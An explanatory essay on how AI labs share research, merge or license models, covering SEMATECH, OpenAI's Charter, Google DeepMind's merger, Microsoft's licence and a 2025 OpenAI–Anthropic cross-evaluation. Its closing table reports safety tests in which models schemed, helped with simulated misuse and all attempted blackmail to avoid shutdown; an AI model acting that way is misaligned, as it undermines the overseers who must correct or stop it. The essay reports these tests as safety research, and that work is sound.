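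Joint decisions solve the problem because the firms count the benefit to both when they set their research budgets. In the table, unit cost falls more than twice as much as it does without sharing, and customers get much of the gain because the firms still compete. If the discoveries overlap, joint decisions only restore the original 12.5 and 75, but at half the total research cost. Kamien and colleagues find that full sharing with joint research decisions gives the highest total benefit to firms and customers when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and in most cases when they compete on price.

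The merged firm has the best technology in the table and the lowest output. It keeps more of the gain from each discovery, so it does more research, but it has no competitor and can hold back supply to keep the price high. It produces 66.7 units, exactly what two competing firms would produce if they did no research at all. Its owners are better off than under any other arrangement, so companies that could choose freely would prefer a merger to joint research even though their customers would not. (The extra research is not guaranteed. *R&D with spillovers* compares two standard models and finds that in one of them separate firms sometimes do more than a monopoly.)

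By contrast, when the firms share nothing (β = 0), joint decisions shrink the reduction in unit cost from 12.5 to 5.9 and lower output from 75 to 70.6. Each firm's research now affects the other only by taking its sales, so they agree to do less of it. Misprints obscured this result in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's original paper, so their erratum restates that when spillovers are small, firms that don't cooperate do more research and produce more. Flamm and Wang therefore reject the inference from lower spending to "sharing", since companies that committed to joint budgets could also have ended up spending less.

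SEMATECH matches none of these arrangements exactly. Its members decided jointly on a small part of their research and competed on the rest, not every American chipmaker joined, and the government paid half of the consortium's budget. But its dues, like joint decisions in the theory, kept members from free-riding. Irwin and Klenow point out that without a minimum contribution, members would have paid almost nothing and relied on what the others contributed.

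### When the research is about safety, and when it speeds a race

One chipmaker's progress can hurt another, but an AI lab's safety research mostly helps its rivals, even those that learn nothing from it, because they share the risk of a catastrophe. Safety research therefore resembles the high-spillover case, in which firms do too little research when they decide separately and more when they decide together.

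An agreement to publish safety findings achieves less than it seems to if each lab still sets its own safety budget, because a lab may cut its own work and rely on the others'. SEMATECH addressed this problem by requiring a fixed contribution from each member. AI labs might similarly commit a minimum share of their computing power and staff to a common safety programme, but they would have to check that the contributions were real. Many SEMATECH members did not send their best people at first, and the staffing improved only after a new chief executive pressed the heads of member companies for particular engineers.

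A common programme could also replace safety work that the labs were already doing. Replacing existing research was mostly a saving for chipmakers, but the benefit is less clear in safety research, where two teams testing the same model may find different faults and nobody yet knows which methods will work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* warns that a shared view of where a technology is heading can lead a whole industry to overlook promising approaches, especially in a young field. It also notes that companies need their own research staff to use joint results, and that most industry consortia, including SEMATECH, support work with a horizon of three to five years. Labs would probably do better to share the testing tools and incident data that everyone needs, and to keep separate teams on the harder problems.

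For research that makes models more capable, the table's ranking is partly reversed. Full sharing with joint decisions benefits customers most, but it also more than doubles technical progress, which brings the danger sooner if capabilities are advancing faster than the means of controlling them. Progress is slowest when firms make decisions jointly but share nothing. This is an agreement to hold back, which in an ordinary industry would be a conspiracy against customers.

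The theory can't show whether a merged AI lab would go faster or slower, because it leaves out both the prize for finishing first and the chance of disaster. A merged chipmaker does more research because it keeps more of the profit, while in Gan's model of a race, labs that act as one slow down because they bear more of the risk they create. Both effects would apply to a real merged lab, and which was stronger would depend on how seriously its owners took the danger.

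SEMATECH's own purpose was to speed up chip development. In the early 1990s it set a goal of shortening the time between generations of chips from three years to two, and MIT Technology Review reports that the industry had kept to the faster pace since the middle of the decade. The consortium was also part of a competition between countries. American companies had taken the idea partly from Japan's joint chip projects of the 1970s, which they believed had helped Japan catch up. In the mid-1990s Japan set up new consortia influenced by SEMATECH.

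## OpenAI and Anthropic, Google Brain and DeepMind: a merger refused and a merger completed

SEMATECH's members shared some of their research and went on competing. In 2018 OpenAI went further, promising that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board proposed a merger to Anthropic, which refused. Google had merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, earlier that year.

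### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI first published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Jack Clark (2018), who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, gave Congress a copy the same month.

The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled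 if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone.

A lab that sincerely promises to stand aside loses little by coming second, so it has little reason to cut safety work. Its promise could also ease the pressure on the leader by removing the threat that this lab will overtake it, but only if the leader believes the promise and no third lab is close behind.

OpenAI asked for nothing in return for its promise. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader rewards the follower for stopping by sharing older technology. Under the Charter, the follower stops and helps the leader, which widens the gap between them. A lab would want such a deal only if it cared more about how AGI turned out than about its own revenue. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell, so it gave up little by making the promise.

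The trigger is vague, and the vagueness matters most in a close race. "Success" could mean building AGI before anyone else. If five equally matched labs were certain to produce AGI within two years, each would have a 20 percent chance of being first, and none would reach the trigger. "Success" could also mean building AGI within two years, whoever is first. All five labs, including OpenAI, might then pass the threshold together, and OpenAI could reasonably deny that another lab was about to get there first. On either reading, the promise applies most clearly when one rival is far ahead, but in the simplest race models, the danger is greatest when the labs are level.

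OpenAI would also decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and whether it had the right values. It would need to know about the rival's unreleased models to judge how close it was, and a company that wanted to keep competing could easily find fault with a rival's caution or values.

### What "assist" leaves open

OpenAI has never specified what help it would give. The help would probably include more than safety findings, since OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the Charter that it expected sharing such research to become more important anyway.

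It could hand over its training code and the research knowledge behind it. The leader would already have working code, but it might find ideas it had missed. Those ideas would probably also make its models more capable and bring AGI sooner, so they would be of little help to a leader that mainly needs more time for testing.

The leader would gain less capability from the weights of a model weaker than its own. Those weights might still be useful for safety, because another team's model may not have the same faults and could help check the leader's work.

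Computing power may be the most valuable thing OpenAI could offer the leading lab. Lending chips would also be a way for OpenAI to stop competing that the leader could verify. The two labs would have to reserve the chips for safety research, or the loan would mostly speed the leader up.

OpenAI could also lend researchers, as SEMATECH's members lent engineers, although it can't force anyone to go. A full merger would include all of these. The commentary *Their principles* nicknames the promise the "merge clause", but the wording doesn't require a merger, since OpenAI could assist another project while remaining separate.

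"Stop competing" is nearly as unclear. OpenAI might give up training frontier models but keep selling access to the ones it has. The revenue could pay for its help to the leader, but the two companies would still compete for the same customers.

### The approach to Anthropic

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a possible replacement. A merger of the two companies would have reunited OpenAI with Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had left senior roles there in 2020 over differences about how to run an AI company, given the technology's pace and risks.

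Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the board proposed the merger as part of its effort to persuade Amodei to take the job, and that it was unclear whether serious discussion followed. *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Reuters, 2023) cited two people briefed on the matter who said Amodei had declined both offers. By Sunday the board had turned to Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, as interim chief executive.

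Ilya Sutskever gave a fuller account in October 2025, when lawyers questioned him for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, and he was its chief scientist and a board member when the board fired Altman. The Information reported that he testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about merging. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he said that other directors supported the idea much more than he did, that the director Helen Toner had suggested it, and that "practical obstacles" ended the talks. Toner publicly disputed his account.

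The accounts agree on the outcome, and Anthropic may well have been interested for a day before refusing. Who proposed the merger remains contested. Sutskever took part in the events and testified under oath, so his account carries more weight than an anonymous briefing, but he was recalling a chaotic weekend from two years earlier.

It is also unclear what the practical obstacles were. The Marketing AI Institute suggests that they involved the companies' complex agreements with investors. This is plausible, since Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, while Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic. A merged company would have had three competing cloud businesses among its backers, each with its own contracts and reasons to object.

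The Charter's promise did not apply to the proposed merger with Anthropic. OpenAI had the stronger model at the time, GPT-4, so under the Charter's logic Anthropic would have stood aside. The board wanted a new chief executive, and the merger was a way to get one.

Still, the idea behind the Charter did surface that week. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalls Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them. Toner's reply makes sense if the mission is a good outcome for humanity, whoever brings it about, although a company that collapses doesn't assist anyone in particular.

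The staff had more power than the directors expected. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within a week. If Anthropic had accepted the merger, it might have acquired OpenAI's code, weights and contracts while most of the people who knew how to use them went elsewhere. Sutskever said the board was inexperienced and the process that led to Altman's removal was rushed. Rival labs probably can't arrange a merger over a weekend if it depends on the goodwill of their researchers.

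### Does the Charter still stand?

For some years the Charter had legal force inside OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the operating agreement, quoted in *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, put the company's duty to its mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission.

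Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, welcomed this. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The group also pointed out that the promise to stop and assist doesn't legally bind the company, because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

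The memorandum itself has some force, because California can take disputes under it to a court in San Francisco and neither side can end it alone. The state would have a fairly simple complaint if OpenAI deleted the Charter from its website, but a much harder case if OpenAI left the Charter in place and declined to help a rival. The memorandum has no provision on whether OpenAI may rewrite the Charter.

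Under the agreement, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, which would be one way to keep the promise to stop competing. The committee has already used milder powers. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. None of the committee's listed powers lets it order OpenAI to assist anyone. OpenAI would need the nonprofit's written approval to sell its material assets, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. A merger would also face the usual review by competition authorities.

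The restructuring made it more expensive to keep the promise. The nonprofit, which is responsible for putting the mission first, received 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will get more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain fears this will lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. Much of this wealth would probably disappear if OpenAI stopped competing, so the nonprofit has far more to lose from OpenAI falling behind than it did in 2018.

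In March 2026 critics argued that the Charter's trigger had already been met. Altman had supplied some of the evidence. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes his prediction that someone would probably develop AGI "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. That forecast alone doesn't prove the critics right, because the term still had almost three years left, longer than the Charter's two, and they would also have to show that a particular rival was likely to beat OpenAI and deserved its help.

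A month later, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new set of five principles for the company that omits the promise. In the closest passage, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter in one way, since it could apply while OpenAI is in the lead. But it describes a pause after which OpenAI continues its work, and it doesn't specify what would trigger the pause.

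The new principles also start from a different fear. In the Charter, OpenAI worried about a race. Altman's first principle is to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, and Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) quotes his wish, borrowing from Tolkien, "for no one to have the ring". If concentrated power is the main danger, giving all of OpenAI's help to whichever lab is ahead looks like a mistake. (Altman has not ruled out concentration altogether, since he listed a merger of the leading labs among possible routes to superintelligence in October 2026.)

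On June 24, 2026, two months after Altman's new principles appeared, the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise to step aside and the two-year trigger. The principles don't repeal the Charter, and the agreement with California still requires OpenAI to publish it. Euronews went too far when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and *Their principles* went too far when it called the promise "gone".

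OpenAI may not act on the promise. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. Not For Private Gain asked the company in September to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman praised commercial competition for driving progress, giving people choice and helping prevent a concentration of power. A rival would be unwise to rely on the Charter when deciding how much time it can spend on safety.

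### Google joins its two labs

OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google. *An Open Letter* reproduces an early message in which Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI. He wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". By then Google owned two of the world's strongest AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. It had started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Google Brain researchers later helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

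DeepMind kept its own management and wanted more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking a legal structure that would prevent a single corporation from controlling powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks.

Google Brain and DeepMind had the same ultimate shareholders but trained separate language models. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had written a one-page memo calling this arrangement stupid. He thought Google was splitting its computing power, best people and best ideas among several projects when it could have been training one excellent model.

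Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the merger on April 20, 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that the new unit, Google DeepMind, would build more capable systems "safely and responsibly", and that combining the two teams with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became its head and told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. Dean became Google's chief scientist. The first big joint project was Gemini, a family of models that Google introduced that December.

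| Labs | Shared technology | Shared decisions | Shared stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 | Published research only | None | Only the common danger |
| Brain and DeepMind before the merger | Some research and infrastructure | Few, below the level of the parent company | Yes, the same shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The merger at Google mainly changed who made the decisions. Brain and DeepMind already shared a financial stake but still duplicated each other's work. Researchers also compete for chips, credit and control over the next model, and shareholders have little influence on any of that. If rival labs only bought shares in each other, their teams might still behave much as Brain and DeepMind did before the merger.

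### Publication, safety and the race outside

Google started becoming more secretive before the merger. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Dean told researchers to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that the lab had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the lab denied that it blocks papers about security flaws. The rivalry with OpenAI explains this secrecy better than the merger does, although the merger gave a single management control over what both groups could publish.

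In April 2024 Pichai moved Google's responsible-AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), reported that their team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by a further 37 percent so far in 2024. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a framework for identifying dangerous capabilities before they cause severe harm.

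These are real improvements, but they don't show that the merger made Google safer. The growth figures cover one team, and they would mean less if the teams building more capable models grew faster. No public figures compare the share of staff or computing power that Brain and DeepMind devoted to safety before the merger with the share Google DeepMind devotes now. Other labs that didn't merge were also expanding their safety teams and publishing similar frameworks in those years.

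Safety staff who work alongside model developers can find problems earlier, but they also face the same deadlines. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

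The race against other companies did not ease. In a February 2025 memo obtained by The New York Times, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told Gemini staff that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended a 60-hour working week. This fits the reasons Pichai and Hassabis gave for merging, which were mainly about speed. Google merged its labs largely to pool their computing power, and Gan's figures for fewer labs do not include the effect of such pooling.

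Google could merge its labs by announcement because it already owned both. It didn't have to negotiate a price or win over outside investors in either lab, and staff who disliked the plan had no rival management to support. OpenAI's board had none of these advantages when it sought a merger with Anthropic in 2023.

The refused merger would also have affected the race differently from the completed one. Google combined two labs that were both behind OpenAI into one stronger competitor, which narrowed OpenAI's lead. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have joined the leader to one of its closest followers, leaving Google further behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that wider gap would be safer, unless it made Google reckless.

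## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and code

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which already had a licence to the models they had built. If they had gone, Microsoft would have had both the technology and the people who understood it, which is most of what a merger provides. They stayed, and the companies remain separate. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, rents it computing power, sells products built on its models and competes with it for customers.

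### The terms from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to shift its focus to building a product. It announced that it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. For years, as Willison has traced, the agreement contained an AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In principle, this kept the most powerful system with OpenAI alone, under the control of a nonprofit.

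The companies needed a way to tell when OpenAI had reached AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter was too loose for a contract worth billions. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test suited an investor who wanted to be repaid first, but it was a poor measure of danger. OpenAI could have built a very dangerous system long before it could earn that much, and Microsoft would still have had rights to that system.

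The 2019 deal may also have let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article about Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI when the deal was made. According to the article, Amodei's first safety demand for the deal was the Charter's promise to assist a rival that got ahead, and he found the provision giving Microsoft this veto as the deal closed. Altman told the magazine that he didn't remember Amodei confronting him about it, and Amodei now runs a competitor. If the account is right, OpenAI had promised to help such a rival but let its main investor veto a merger, which would be the most complete form of help.

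Microsoft's rights grew as it invested more. In 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which other companies could use only through OpenAI's API. In January 2025, Microsoft said its rights covered OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its assistant Copilot (Microsoft, 2025). The contract ran through 2030.

The fullest public description of the licence dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) listed the following rights:

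| OpenAI's property | Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|
| Models and products, including weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Data-centre hardware and software | Microsoft keeps its existing rights |
| Confidential methods for developing models, and models meant only for research or internal use | Until experts verify AGI or through 2030, whichever is first |
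| Consumer hardware | None |

The second-to-last row is the unusual one, because a lab that keeps its strongest model for internal use normally hides it from every competitor, but these terms gave Microsoft rights to it. Pre-training code isn't listed among the items Microsoft keeps for longer, so it presumably counts as a confidential method. If so, Microsoft could keep the finished models but lose the means of building a successor.

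The agreement also required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Previously OpenAI could make that declaration alone, and it had a reason to do so early, because AGI would free it from the licence and from sharing revenue with Microsoft.

Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Its contract had previously barred it from doing so without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone declared AGI, it would have to stay within limits on computing power. These limits could have restricted the pace of development, but the companies set them "significantly larger" than the systems behind the leading models of the day, so they had no immediate effect.

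In February 2026 the two companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed. Two months later they replaced the terms that depended on it. Under the April agreement, as Microsoft (2026) described it, the licence to models and products still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI can sell its products on any company's cloud, and Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

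Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is clearly right about the payments, and the October agreement had already extended the model licence past AGI. The April announcement doesn't cover confidential research methods, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's access to those still ends when OpenAI reaches AGI.

Under the clause's original terms, Microsoft would have lost its licence if OpenAI built AGI. This made losing the race to AGI worse for Microsoft and gave it a strong reason to develop a substitute. Dropping the clause reduces that pressure. It also means that if OpenAI builds AGI before 2033, Microsoft will have the right to use it too, subject to guardrails that neither company has described publicly.

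### What Microsoft received in practice

Although Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, only a "select few teams" at the company could see the code base and model weights, according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report quoted by Lokmat Times. Restricting access is sensible security, since each extra person with access could leak the files, but it also means that the licence transferred less know-how than its wording suggests.

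The best-known dispute was over know-how. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In March 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had complained on a video call that OpenAI was not providing documentation of how it had made o1 reason this way. OpenAI may have believed that it had met its obligations. But the complaint is plausible, because a company can run a model from its weights without learning how to train the next one. The October 2025 agreement defines research methods separately and ends Microsoft's rights to them earlier, which looks like an attempt to settle this kind of dispute.

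OpenAI had good reasons to explain as little as the contract allowed, since sharing a training method would have narrowed its lead and could not be undone.

Microsoft developed its small Phi models partly by distilling OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. Labs that sell access through an API usually try to prevent distillation, but Microsoft was in a much better position to do it than an ordinary customer.

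Microsoft also supplied technology to OpenAI, which developed its frontier models on Microsoft's supercomputers. Without them, OpenAI would probably have had less to license. The partnership therefore sped up the leading lab while giving a second company access to the results.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

The two companies shared some decisions about release. In a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, which the companies had set up in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a further product. Teams from both companies then prepared documents for the board on the model's risks, their tests and the measures they had taken. GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft reviewed its own products separately, because a model can behave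 differently once engineers connect it to a search engine or give it new instructions.

This goes well beyond an ordinary licence. On paper, neither company could release a sufficiently capable model until people from both had reviewed it. The second review gave Microsoft's testers a chance to find faults that OpenAI's had missed.

In 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had completed its review. The New Yorker reported that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of the test when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the required review "just was kind of completely ignored".

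A Wall Street Journal report, summarised by Windows Central, describes the same test and the missing approval, as does a book by the Journal's Keach Hagey, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. These accounts may rely on some of the same people. The strongest confirmation comes from Microsoft, which first denied testing GPT-4 in India and later acknowledged it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

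No account links the test to serious harm. It matters because it shows how easily Microsoft could go ahead without the board's approval. The approval requirement was a promise between two companies, and nothing in the software stopped Microsoft from running a model it already had. OpenAI couldn't have solved this by keeping the weights on its own machines, because the machines it used belonged to Microsoft. It could have threatened to withhold the next model, but the threat would have been hard to carry out because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

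OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had decided. Hagey writes that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner later discovered it had approved only one. A joint review protects the public less if the people responsible for each company's mission don't see the results.

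OpenAI warned Microsoft not to hurry GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Today (2023), but Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Within days, users reported that the chatbot insulted them, lied and sulked, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Microsoft says it had tested the product extensively with OpenAI before the launch, including several rounds of attempts to make it misbehave. The two companies' testers had either missed the problem or underestimated it.

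OpenAI's newer safeguards might not prevent a repeat. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the committee oversees "OpenAI and its controlled affiliates", and OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft. thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* reproduces that wording from the Delaware attorney general's summary. The licence might give OpenAI a similar right to stop Microsoft's use of a model, but the companies mentioned neither such a right nor the joint board when they announced the terms of October 2025 and April 2026. A lab that gives another company its weights would do well to put the release conditions in the licence, with an outside auditor and a penalty large enough to matter to the licensee.

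### One fewer racer, for a time

Until October 2025, the arrangement resembled Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which a leader shares technology and a follower gives up the race. Microsoft, which had the money, chips and engineers to become a frontier lab, received OpenAI's models and agreed not to pursue AGI by itself. If it had built a competing lab in 2019 instead, the race would probably have had one more serious contestant.

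The licence only partly resembles Stafford and Trager's theoretical bargain, in which the leader hands over older discoveries and the follower doesn't pay for the leader's research. Microsoft sometimes had OpenAI's newest model before the public did, and it helped fund OpenAI's research. That money made OpenAI a faster competitor to Google, which responded by merging its own labs. The licence kept Microsoft from racing, but it probably made the race among the other companies more intense.

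Microsoft and OpenAI competed for sales despite their partnership. The Information describes Microsoft as a large investor in OpenAI with a right to sell OpenAI's software, and as its rival for business customers. A company could buy GPT-4 from either. This competition affected who earned the money from a given model more than it pushed either company to train the next one sooner.

The ban on pursuing AGI alone did not stop Microsoft from training its own models. It released MAI-1-preview in August 2025, two months before the new agreement lifted the ban. In June 2026 it introduced MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model not distilled or fine-tuned from another developer's model. Microsoft AI's (2026) first design principle was that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", on the grounds that a model that imitates another is quicker to build but harder to steer. The approach also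 had a commercial advantage not stated in the paper, since Microsoft can still use a model built without OpenAI's technology after the licence ends.

MAI-Thinking-1 did not put Microsoft level with the leaders. It uses 35 billion parameters, or weights, at a time, and Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026) describes it as a midsized model meant to compete on cost. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that people preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in blind comparisons. But the same announcement presents it as a step towards "Humanist Superintelligence", which suggests that Microsoft wants to do more than resell someone else's work.

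By July 2026 Microsoft was replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some product features. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft did this where its own models were cheaper or where customers needed their data kept in a particular place. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most Copilot traffic.

So the licence did not permanently stop Microsoft from competing. It probably held back Microsoft's own efforts while the ban lasted, and access to good models still makes it less urgent for Microsoft to match the best ones itself. The companies also still cooperate on some research. In November 2026, Suleyman said Microsoft had published a result for its MAI-2 base model with OpenAI's permission and that the two companies would share progress on pre-training, according to Sina's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议*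 (2026).

### What the shares add

Microsoft's shares in OpenAI gave it a reason to care whether OpenAI prospered, which a licence alone would not have done. After the restructuring, it held about 27 percent of the company, worth roughly $135 billion. That stake still leaves Microsoft with almost three-quarters of its incentive to compete. If it wins a customer who would have brought OpenAI $100 in profit, and earns the same $100 itself, its shares lose about $27 in value, so it is $73 better off.

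The same arithmetic works in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If OpenAI is ahead by 0.3 and its victory would be worth nothing to Microsoft, OpenAI can keep its lead only at a safety level of 0.3 or below. If Microsoft would receive 27 percent of the value of OpenAI's victory, its loss if OpenAI wins falls from 1 to 0.73, and OpenAI can keep its lead at a safety level of up to 0.3 / 0.73, or about 0.41. This example doesn't estimate the real risk, but it illustrates why it matters who owns whose shares. Microsoft's stake makes it less keen to overtake OpenAI, but OpenAI has no comparable stake in Microsoft, and it stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's revenue in April 2026.

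The other payments tie the companies together more tightly than the shares alone would. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI accounts for about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an analysis of company filings described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

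Microsoft therefore has strong reasons to want OpenAI to succeed, but less reason to want it to be careful. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which it can pay for more easily if it sells more and trains larger models. A delay for safety testing would reduce Microsoft's income as well as OpenAI's. Shared stakes reduce rivalry between two companies, but they can also give both a reason to move quickly.

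### Apple and Gemini

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a narrower arrangement, a multi-year agreement under which the next generation of Apple's AI models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and private cloud servers. The companies announced no exchange of shares and no joint board to review releases.

Apple and Google's joint statement leaves open whether Apple may alter Gemini's weights or train smaller models on Gemini's answers. The right to train smaller models would matter more for competition, because it would let Apple keep some of Gemini's abilities in its own models. For now Apple is mainly a buyer that needs a good model for its phones, and it competes with Google far more in selling devices than in frontier research. Licensing a model to Apple is therefore much less risky for Google than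 licensing it to OpenAI would be.

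## Rival labs testing each other's models and negotiating common rules

Labs can check each other's work, or agree on how fast to build, without handing over a model or any shares. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and by September 2026 they were discussing common safety rules with Google. Microsoft and Apple, by contrast, each wanted another company's model for their own products.

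### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results together in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini.

Each lab gave the other API access to its models and relaxed some of the safeguards around them, such as filters that would have blocked the more dangerous test questions. OpenAI (2025) says it wanted to learn what the models might attempt under pressure, so its results don't estimate how often they would misbehave in ordinary use. The Anthropic results below come from a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

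| Tester | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's training): 60 questions, about 20 versions of each | All the reasoning models did well; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70 percent; o3 and o4-mini gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
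| OpenAI | Scheming: 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |
| Anthropic | Helping with simulated misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than Claude or o3 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Every model tried it when the scenario offered a clear chance and a strong motive |
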